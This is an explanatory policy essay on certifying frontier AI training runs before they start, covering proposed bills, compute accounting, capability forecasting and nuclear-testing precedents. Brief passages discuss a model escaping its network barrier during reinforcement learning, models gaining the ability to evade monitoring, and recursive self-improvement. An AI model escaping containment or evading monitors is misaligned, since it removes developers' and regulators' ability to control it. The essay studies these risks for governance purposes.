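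Under the draft bill, a developer would not need anyone's approval for a training run, and the word "imminent" means a judge seems unlikely to act against a model that does not exist yet. The draft also bars every other federal agency from halting a model's development or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House. Both bills would let the government halt deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

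### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that went considerably further than his company's draft. It was based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (independent assessors inside the company), speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Developers would assess risks when training starts, whereas Anthropic had long advocated assessments for commercially released models. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

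The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the cycle and give people time to study each model.

A developer could include this limit in a run certificate. Suppose it finishes a model on 1 February and wants the model's help designing a run planned for March. Under a 60-day wait, the model could not help until 2 April, so the developer would have to certify that its engineers had used only older models to design the March run, and keep records of which models they used. This could be hard to check. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, so a new model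 could easily contribute to the next run by accident.

Amodei opposes a complete pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that developers can build AI safely and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. His essay also conflicts with the October draft on state law. The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas.

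Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports requiring audited risk assessments but doubts that the requirement would constrain developers. He asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks a determined developer could game them, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. A run certificate limited to compute and hardware would be harder to game, because an auditor could compare it with chip records.

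### What Anthropic did voluntarily

Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the speed limit for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future models. Safety work is exempt. In the example, Anthropic could start using its new model for this research on 15 February, well before the March run. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

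The company also promised to extend the delay to its next model, already at least six weeks, if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that it freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

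These steps put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. But Anthropic decides for itself when the delay has lasted long enough, so these steps do not amount to approval by anyone else.

### OpenAI's capability limits

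Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold.

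OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could still monitor what their models were doing. A perplexity threshold could work as a condition for starting a run only if developers could forecast a model's perplexity before training it.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested the idea on 22 November, acknowledged this problem. It adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's own figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should lie, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman described the limits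 as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI bases its case for common standards on its own experience. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful. An agreement between companies would help only if each could check on the others, and OpenAI has not yet proposed a way to do that.

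The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Limit | Decision point | Decider | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum proposal (2023) | Oversight above one compute threshold, default ban above another | During the run, or before it above the higher threshold | Inspectors, or an expert board and governments | Inspectors can pause the run |
| SB 1047, early text (2024) | No unreasonable risk of critical harm from models above 10^26 operations | Before training | Developer | Perjury charge for a false certificate; fines of up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost |
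| SB 1047, vetoed text (2024) | Reasonable care with models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safeguards before training, risk judged before wider use | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Fines of up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty (2025) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval needed above 10^22 | Before training | International coalition | Economic sanctions, visa bans, disruption of the project |
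| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | No imminent risk above $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | When the risk becomes imminent | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Suspension of the model |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Safeguards that match capabilities; 60 to 90 day wait | Before training, deployment or use in AI research | Agencies or licensed third parties | Refusal to allow training or deployment |
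| OpenAI's limits (November 2026) | Successive capability thresholds | Before crossing each threshold | AI companies, by agreement | None named |

### Regulating companies instead of runs

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should target large AI developers rather than particular models. A company might come under regulation once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop models at the frontier.

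They use SB 1047 to show what can go wrong with a threshold based on training compute. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more ordinary models, and a regulator may struggle to keep it up to date. A model's abilities also depend increasingly on the software around it and the computing power used to run it. Some risks have little to do with any one model, such as a company failing to protect its algorithmic secrets or an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

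This is a good argument against using a run's size alone to decide which companies to regulate, but a less convincing one against certifying runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements might concern models, as long as these are part of wider regulation of the company. A law could select companies by their spending and then make them certify every large run.

Selecting companies only by spending would create another gap. One of the triggers in Anthropic's framework is spending $1 billion a year on AI research. A new company that raised $113 million, rented 20,000 chips and carried out only the example run would spend far less than that. If the run itself is dangerous, the law should probably cover anyone who attempts it.

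### Licences without published standards

Ball has also warned against letting officials refuse permission without saying what they require. His June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, which he says does not represent OpenAI's views, argues that the supposedly voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 had become a licensing system in practice. The government had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model and was limiting who could use OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Ball writes that nobody, apparently including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. He expected the officials to keep refusing until they had a standard.

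Anthropic attributed the loss of access to export controls and restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted them. The episode illustrates Ball's point that an unclear standard can be costly, since developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. Delays before training also cost money. At $2 an hour each, 20,000 reserved H100s cost $960,000 a day, so waiting a month for a decision would cost about $29 million unless the developer found other work for them.

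The objection is much stronger for some limits than for others. Under a published cap of 10^26 FLOP with a clear counting rule, a developer can work out whether a plan complies and can challenge a regulator that miscounts. If the law instead requires "sufficient" safeguards, as OpenAI proposes, or safeguards that match a model's capabilities, as Amodei does, the developer depends on the regulator's judgement. Legislators who want safeguard rules like these could reduce the problem by making the regulator publish its criteria and reply by a deadline. They would still have to accept some vagueness, because nobody yet has a reliable standard for safe training.

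### Rules written by incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of proposing rules that would protect the leading companies from competition. He argues that these companies would help write the rules because they can afford large legal teams, and would then "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) paraphrases him. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

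Others had questioned Anthropic's motives earlier in the year, when it first suggested slowing down. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, said the company wanted the government "to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the suggestion cost-free rhetoric ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The later six-week delay makes it harder to argue that the suggestion was cost-free.

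Most of these proposals would exempt small companies because the thresholds are so high. That only partly answers Le Pogam, since a successful newcomer would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. But not all of the proposals came from companies that stand to gain from regulation. Wiener is a legislator, and Scher and colleagues' treaty would outlaw the main business of every leading AI company.

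The signs of self-interest in Anthropic's draft bill appear more in its restraints on the government than in burdens on small rivals. Only one department could seek to suspend a model, it would need a judge's order, and the danger would have to be enormous and imminent. There are respectable reasons for each restraint, especially after the events of June, but together they would leave Anthropic free to start any training run it liked.

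## What can a developer know about a run before it starts?

Before a run starts, a developer can calculate fairly accurately how much compute the run will use. The developer can also design the run to keep the model away from outside systems, and test that design, but cannot be certain that it will keep the model isolated. The developer can only forecast what the finished model will be able to do, and such forecasts range from very good to useless.

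Binding limits fall into three kinds. Input limits, such as a cap of 10^26 FLOP, restrict the compute, data and hardware that go into a run. Conduct limits, such as a ban on touching outside systems, restrict what happens during the run, including whether the model can reach the internet, what the developer monitors and when the run must stop. Outcome limits, such as a ban on "superintelligent" AI, restrict the resulting model's abilities or the harm it might do. One law can combine these kinds. The early text of SB 1047 used an input threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covered, then required them to certify an outcome.

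### Estimating compute in two ways

The Commission's architecture-based formula, which researchers often write as C ≈ 6ND (N for parameters, D for tokens), gives 7.2×10^25 FLOP for the example's pre-training. The developer can check this figure against the chips it plans to use. Suppose it has booked 50,000 chips for 3.6 million seconds, or about 42 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about the same as an H100, and the engineers expect to achieve 40 per cent of that:

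50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600,000 = 7.2×10^25 FLOP.

An exact match in a real plan would be slightly suspicious, because someone might have picked the 40 per cent to make the numbers agree. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 estimates. A developer working from its own plans should be able to get closer agreement.

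If the hardware estimate for the example were 1.4 times the other estimate, it would be 1.008×10^26 FLOP, just over the cap. Erben and colleagues recommend reporting both estimates and using their geometric mean, which would be about 8.5×10^25 FLOP. Using the mean makes sense for a notification threshold, where a modest error rarely matters, but under a hard cap it would hide the possibility that the run would exceed the limit. The developer should use the higher figure until it can explain the difference.

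Both formulas are products, so a 10 per cent error in one input causes a 10 per cent error in the result. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Planned | Actual | Resulting compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4×10^11 | 4.2×10^11 | 7.6×10^25 |
| Training tokens | 3×10^13 | 3.3×10^13 | 7.9×10^25 |
| Chips | 50,000 | 55,000 | 7.9×10^25 |
| Duration | 42 days | 50 days | 8.6×10^25 |
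| Utilisation | 40% | 50% | 9.0×10^25 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 60% | 1.08×10^26 |

Errors also compound. If the number of chips, their speed, the duration and the utilisation are each 10 per cent higher than planned, the total is 1.05×10^26 and the run exceeds the cap.

Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent, so the same booking could deliver between 3.6×10^25 and 1.08×10^26 FLOP. At 60 per cent, the chips would process the planned 3×10^13 tokens in 28 days, leaving two weeks of booked time. The developer would exceed the cap only if it used that time to keep training. The certificate should therefore fix the number of tokens, use the hardware figure as a check, and state what the chips will do if the run finishes early.

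The 6ND rule is an approximation that leaves out some of the work a model does to relate the tokens in a text to one another. This work grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare a simple estimate of 3.8×10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06×10^25, about 7 per cent higher. Most of that model's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and a run that mainly used very long texts would need the detailed calculation. The rule can also overestimate the computation for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, unless only those parameters are counted. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its pre-training would take 7.2×10^24 FLOP.

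The developer's estimate should leave a margin below the cap. The margin might allow 7 per cent for the approximation, 10 per cent for extra tokens and 2 per cent for work repeated after hardware failures. Together these come to about 20 per cent, so the estimate should be no higher than 8.3×10^25 FLOP. The example's pre-training run is within this limit. These allowances are a judgement, not an official standard, and a developer with good records could justify smaller ones. The developer should also program the job to stop automatically at, say, 9.5×10^25 FLOP, since the training software already counts tokens.

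### What the total should include

A safety margin covers errors of measurement. It is no help if the developer and the regulator disagree about which work counts.

Suppose that, before the final pre-training run, the developer uses 0.4×10^25 FLOP for small experiments, 2×10^25 for a large attempt that it abandons, and 0.5×10^25 to generate private training data with another model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer would count the compute for the generated data but not for the experiments or the abandoned attempt, and the total including the final run would be 7.7×10^25. If the regulator counted everything, the total would be 1.01×10^26, and the project would exceed the cap.

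Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers should count all the compute a project uses, except the compute behind existing open resources and the compute used for activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society. They would allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the thresholds and standards regularly.

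They criticise the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The Forum recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include anything from them. Erben and colleagues agree with the Forum, and compare such experiments to earlier research that everyone in the field builds on.

The Forum's reasoning is defensible for a cap meant to limit how capable a model becomes. But it is awkward to apply before a run, when nobody knows which branches the developer will discard. A developer could plan two versions at 6×10^25 FLOP each, keep the better one, and report 6×10^25 although it had used 1.2×10^26. A certificate issued before the run should therefore count every branch that might become the final model.

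Casper and colleagues' exceptions also cause problems under a hard cap. If the developer added the example run to an open model someone else had trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, it would report only 7.2×10^25. The Commission would count all 1.32×10^26, because it includes the compute used to produce any weights a developer builds on. Casper and colleagues exempt safety work to avoid penalising caution, but Erben and colleagues object that techniques for making a model safer often make it more capable too. It seems simpler to count the compute used for safety work.

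The compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate than the compute for pre-training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides reinforcement learning compute into three parts: generating the model's attempts, learning from them and scoring them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the example model generated 9×10^12 tokens and learned from all of them, generation would take 0.72×10^25 FLOP and learning 2.16×10^25. Together these are the additional 40 per cent that put the example over the cap in earlier sections. If the developer left out generation, the total would be 9.36×10^25 FLOP, and the model would appear to comply.

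Leaving out generation can produce much larger errors. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that generating each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and training on it took only 10^11, so counting only the training steps would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Scoring can also take substantial compute. The report on a family of language models called *Thomson* (2026) uses the Commission's hardware formula and includes 32 chips used throughout each reinforcement-learning stage only to run a model that judged the answers.

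The developer chooses the number of pre-training tokens, but the amount of text in reinforcement learning depends partly on how long the model's attempts turn out to be. If they are twice as long as expected, generating them takes roughly twice as much compute. A signer can promise a maximum number of generated tokens and stop the stage when it reaches that number.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest that American regulators count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They base this on evidence that fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent of that compute improves performance by about 2 per cent, a statistically significant amount. Under a hard cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could abuse this rule by pre-training with 9.9×10^25 FLOP and fine-tuning with another 14 per cent, using 1.13×10^26 in total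 while officially remaining below the cap. Erben and colleagues propose exempting minor operations from detailed tracking if they total less than 20 per cent. Their proposal has the same weakness under a hard cap, though they intended it for thresholds where only differences of about tenfold matter.

How to count compute for distillation is even less settled. The Commission does not count the compute that trained the parent model, while Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to allow for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes the widest count, which would include every computation that could have changed the model's output if its result had been different, traced back until a human made a significant change to the input. This would cover all the relevant compute, but also a great deal that nobody can measure.

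Casper and colleagues' itemised report would be the most useful format for a certificate. If the developer lists pre-training, abandoned attempts, generated data and each later stage separately, a reviewer can calculate the total under any of these rules. The signer still has to certify compliance with the rule in the law.

### Data and hardware

A developer can certify other inputs in much the same way. It can state which chips it will use and where they are. It can also list its datasets and record a digital fingerprint of every file, so that an outsider can later detect a substitution.

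It is harder to certify that a dataset contains nothing forbidden. If a collection includes a million documents on a banned subject and a filter removes 99 per cent of them, 10,000 remain. The signer can honestly say that the company ran a named filter with a measured error rate, but not that the data is clean. No one can inspect beforehand the text that the model will generate during the run, although the developer can commit to filtering it in the same way.

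### Conduct during the run

Some conduct limits apply to the developer's staff. An officer can promise that engineers will keep complete logs, review alerts every day and stop the job at 9.5×10^25 FLOP. The promise is honest if the company intends to keep it and has assigned the people and equipment needed.

Staying within some limits depends on whether a barrier will work. Before a reinforcement-learning run in which the model operates computers, engineers can inspect the network and try to get out of it. If 300 varied attempts all fail, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 1 per cent. But the model might make a million attempts at its tasks during training, and even a success rate of one in 100,000 would mean about ten escapes. Some of the model's attempts might also use a method that the engineers never considered.

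Before a run starts, the signer can describe the barrier between the model and outside systems, certify that engineers tested it, and report the results, but can only predict that the model will not reach any outside system. If the law makes the developer liable for any breach regardless of fault, the developer may have to accept that risk, but confident wording in the certificate does not make the barrier stronger. A physically disconnected network would justify more confidence than software rules on a connected one.

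### Predicting the average error

Outcomes are harder still, with one important exception. Developers can often predict quite precisely how well a language model will predict text.

They measure this by the model's loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all positions, of minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

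A scaling law describes how the loss falls as training grows. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. A developer trains a series of small models, finds the values of E, A and α that fit them best, and uses the curve to predict the loss of a larger one. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would reduce the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent.

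In a well-known demonstration, described in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, so it could have made the same forecast before the run started.

Such forecasts work partly because the loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens. An ability can depend on only a few of them, and it can seem to appear suddenly even when the model improves steadily at each step of a task. For example, if a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the task about 1 per cent of the time. The success rate rises to 36 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy per step, and to 82 per cent at 99 per cent.

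### Forecasting particular abilities

Researchers disagree about how predictable benchmark results are. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a curve directly from training compute to accuracy and reports that scores on several popular benchmarks rise predictably, including when the ratio of tokens to parameters changes.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data and models from two earlier projects and found that most tasks followed no predictable scaling law, even when the training and test data were held constant. Some scores jumped suddenly, some fell before rising, and some followed no trend at all. A law that worked in one experimental set-up could fail in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably.

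The two findings are compatible if predictability depends on the benchmark and the training method. In that case, a signer would first have to show that the ability in question is predictable.

The gap in compute between the small models and the planned one also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by holding out the largest model and predicting its results from models trained with less compute. On the benchmark it examined, forecasts were useful when those models came within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For the example run, this means training a test model with about 7×10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the main run's compute. A regulator could reasonably expect a developer to use that much on a test.

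When the small models all score close to zero, there is no trend to extend to a larger one. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by making the test easier in a controlled way. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, another shows it the whole solution with some words hidden, and a third mixes its predictions for each token with those of a stronger model. The small models' accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help. The paper fits a single curve for accuracy against both compute and help, and uses it to predict how a large model would score with no help.

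They tried this on models trained with between 3×10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Without hints, models below 10^22 FLOP scored little better than zero. When given the solution with half its words hidden, every model from 9×10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7 per cent. Using the third method and only models of up to 10^20 FLOP, the researchers predicted the largest model's accuracy of 25.9 per cent to within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they added models of up to 10^22 FLOP. Across several model families, and with two much harder benchmarks included, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

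This is a big improvement, and it covers a thousandfold increase in compute. But the largest model in the series used only about 1/720 of the compute in the example run. The larger models also already existed, so the test used known results. Van Adrichem and colleagues also exclude from their main comparisons any case where every model in a family scored zero, because predicting another zero would be trivial. A signer would worry about that case, because the next model might be the first to succeed.

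The method also needs either problems with reference solutions or help from a stronger model. Researchers can meet this requirement in mathematics, but they may have neither for an ability that no model has yet shown, such as evading a new kind of monitoring.

Suppose a law banned models that scored above 50 per cent on a test of hacking skill. A forecast of 20 per cent, with a typical error of about 4 points, would give the developer good reason to proceed, but a forecast of 47 per cent would not be enough to certify the run. Even the lower forecast should come with a record of the method's past errors, because a median error of 4.3 points means that half of the errors were larger.

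*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) achieves smaller errors by using data from the training run itself. It trains a neural network on public checkpoints to predict a run's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a conventional curve. These inputs don't exist until training has begun, so the method could help a developer decide at 40 per cent of the run whether to continue to 60 per cent, but it is of little use to the officer who must certify the run before it starts.

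### Abilities added after pre-training

All these forecasts assume that the developer knows how it will train and use the model after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Erben and colleagues describe a small model whose score on GSM8K rose from 45 to 68 per cent after specialised training that used about 2 per cent of the original run's compute. A forecast based on pre-training alone would have missed most of that gain.

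A model can also do better if it uses more computing power on each answer (inference compute). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in inference compute can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute, within limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing training-compute regimes and finds that none imposes duties on inference. A correct certificate of the example run's 7.2×10^25 FLOP could still be a poor guide to what the model can do for a customer with a large computing budget.

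*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the AI company Cohere, disputes that compute is a good guide to capability at all. It cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B. This example compares parameter counts, not training compute, and newer models benefit from better methods. It is still a fair warning against assuming that a model trained with little compute will be weak.

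### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's proposal to set capability limits partly by perplexity looks attractive on this evidence, because perplexity is the outcome developers can forecast best and they can measure it throughout training with little compute. A law could set a minimum perplexity on a fixed collection of texts, and the developer could program the run to stop before the model's perplexity falls below it. That would turn an outcome limit into a conduct limit, which is much easier to certify.

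It is difficult to infer a model's abilities from its perplexity. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes research where loss corresponded closely to capability across models of different sizes and designs, as long as the pre-training data stayed the same. A perplexity limit might therefore track capability fairly well within one company's series of models, but companies use different data from one another and change their own from one model to the next. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found that models with better perplexity did not always do better on tasks.

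The result would depend heavily on the choice of test text. A developer could improve its model's predictions of computer code while letting its predictions of sports reports get worse, and the average loss might not change. It could also keep the test text secret or choose a collection that suited its model. A regulator could prevent some of this by holding the texts itself and measuring loss per character rather than per token, since companies divide text into tokens differently.

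Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. It rewards a model for completing tasks, not for predicting ordinary text, so it can greatly improve the model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A model could learn to break into computers while staying within the limit.

Perplexity would be a reasonable trigger for extra tests during a run, but it is too loosely related to danger to serve as the binding limit, particularly across companies.

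### Claims a signer can honestly make

The wording of a certificate should reflect how the signing officer knows each claim. The officer can state a planned input as a fact about the plan, a barrier as a design with test results, and a benchmark score as a forecast with an error range. Mixing these up could make an honest mistake look like a false statement, or let a dishonest officer present a guess as a guarantee.

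| Claim | Can the officer sign it before the run? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training will use less than 10^26 FLOP under a named counting rule | Yes, if the plan covers every stage and leaves a margin | Both calculations, an itemised account and an automatic stop |
| The training data has passed a named filter | Yes, for data that already exists | File fingerprints and the filter's error rate |
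| The computers have no known route to outside systems | Yes | Network design and results of escape attempts |
| The model will not reach an outside system | Only as a prediction | Monitoring throughout the run |
| Perplexity on a fixed text will stay above a set value | As a forecast, or as a promise to stop | Scaling experiments, then regular measurements |
| A benchmark score will stay below a limit | As a forecast, if the expected score is far below the limit | Past forecasting errors, then checkpoint tests |
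| The model will lack a dangerous ability | No | Checkpoint tests, including tests after reinforcement learning |

For the claims that depend on the model's abilities, the officer can promise a procedure instead of a result. In the example, the developer could commit to testing a checkpoint after every 10^25 FLOP, or seven times during pre-training, and to stopping if the model scored above 40 per cent on a test where the legal limit was 50. The 10-point gap allows for improvement between tests and for abilities the testers failed to bring out. A failed test would end the run without making the certificate false, because the officer never promised that the model would pass.

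## How have other fields certified tests in advance?

Weapons laboratories, reactor operators, drug companies and aircraft makers have all had to show that a dangerous test or a new design would stay within limits before they went ahead. None used a document exactly like a run certificate, but their systems ran for decades and left records of what went wrong. The most instructive is probably the record of Boeing's 737 MAX, a passenger jet whose safety assessment no longer matched the aircraft by the time airlines flew it.

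### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the limit kept both countries from testing much larger warheads, which they had often done in the 1960s.

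Like a compute cap, the treaty limited size rather than danger. A 140-kiloton warhead is hardly harmless.

Weapon designers could not predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for just under the limit might exceed it. The Soviet Union raised the idea of a "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974, and it worked out the terms with the United States over the next two years. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either country could demand consultations about them. The United States added that it would examine each Soviet breach to make sure the breach was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

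A country that planned a 145-kiloton test and got 155 kilotons would therefore have had to explain the breach, while one that planned 160 could not honestly have called its breach unintended. But the two governments did not define "slight" in the understanding, and neither could see what yield the other's designers had planned.

Even the actual yield was hard to measure, because each country relied on its own seismic instruments and the same explosion produces a different signal depending on the surrounding rock. The treaty's original protocol called for the two sides to exchange the yields of some tests and geological data about their test sites, so that each could calibrate its instruments. The exchange had to wait until the treaty was ratified in 1990, although both countries announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit. Meanwhile, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union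 of likely violations. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, concluded in 1988 that the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance.

Later that year each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these Joint Verification Experiments with leading to ratification.

A new protocol, agreed in June 1990, tied the amount of checking to the planned yield. The testing country had to give at least 200 days' notice of a test planned to exceed 35 kilotons, and the other country could then send inspectors. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the inspectors could also measure the yield on site by the hydrodynamic method, which used a cable lowered into the ground near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable faster in a larger explosion, so inspectors could estimate the yield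 from the speed. The US government put the method's error at about 30 per cent, so even a reading of 180 kilotons would not have proved a violation.

A country could have tried to keep inspectors away by declaring a 150-kiloton test as a 30-kiloton one. But seismic instruments abroad would still have recorded the explosion, and they were accurate enough to show that the yield was five times the declared figure. Inspectors could measure the yield more precisely, but their access depended on an honest declaration, so the cruder seismic check was essential.

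### Keeping radioactive material underground

American nuclear tests also had to satisfy the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed testing only underground and required countries to keep radioactive debris within their borders. A ban on letting an AI model interact with outside systems poses a similar problem, because the tester has to rely on a barrier. In *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), the Office of Technology Assessment described both treaty limits and the system that developed around them.

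The system came out of an accident in 1970, when a test in Nevada called Baneberry vented a massive amount of radioactive material. Trackers followed the material as far as the Canadian border. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, suspended them for seven months and reorganised its review panel, adding members who knew more about geology and groundwater. The new Containment Evaluation Panel first met in March 1971.

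By then, engineers had already learned to leave a margin. According to the report's chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, their first rule for how deep to bury a device came from a single test in 1957:

depth in feet = 300 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3)

The testers buried the next few devices deeper than the rule required because it was convenient to mine tunnels further down. In October 1958 they tested the rule by burying a device called Blanca at exactly the required depth, and the explosion vented. They first added a few hundred feet to the required depth, and by the 1980s they were using a multiplier of about 400 instead of 300, with a minimum depth of 600 feet.

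They also based the burial depth on the highest yield the device could credibly produce, which was often much higher than the expected yield. If a device designed for 20 kilotons could credibly reach 40, the later rule required burying it about 1,370 feet deep instead of 1,090.

The Containment Evaluation Panel had a chairman and up to 11 members. Six represented the weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos, Sandia National Laboratory, the Defense Nuclear Agency, the US Geological Survey and the Desert Research Institute. The others were chosen for their expertise. The panel's charter called it independent, but some of these organisations sponsored the tests it reviewed.

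The panel did not vote. Each member made a statement for the record and put the planned test into a category:

- **A:** high confidence that the explosion would stay contained.
- **B:** less confidence, but still enough.
- **C:** some doubt.
- **Unable to categorise.**

A test counted as contained only if normal monitoring equipment detected no radioactivity outside the test site and there was no unanticipated release inside it. The members were not allowed to consider the test's cost, schedule or purpose.

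The panel could only advise. The manager of the Department of Energy's Nevada office decided whether to ask for permission to detonate, and by 1989 no manager had submitted a request for a test that any panel member had rated C. One test, Mundo in 1984, went forward with an "unable to categorise" rating.

According to the chapter *The Nuclear Testing Program*, the manager's office prepared a package called a Detonation Authority Request. It contained a description of the test, the containment plan, the panel's recommendations, a safety study and a review of whether the test complied with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Officials at the Department's Office of Military Application had to approve the request. Preparations for the test continued while they considered it, but nobody took an irreversible step before the final approval.

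This package is the closest of these precedents to a run certificate, because officials had to explain before the test why the plan complied with a treaty they could not waive. They also checked whether workers had built what the plan described. At a formal briefing the day before the explosion, the laboratory reported whether it had met the containment requirements, including whether the plugs in the hole had hardened. After any delay, officials repeated the relevant meetings.

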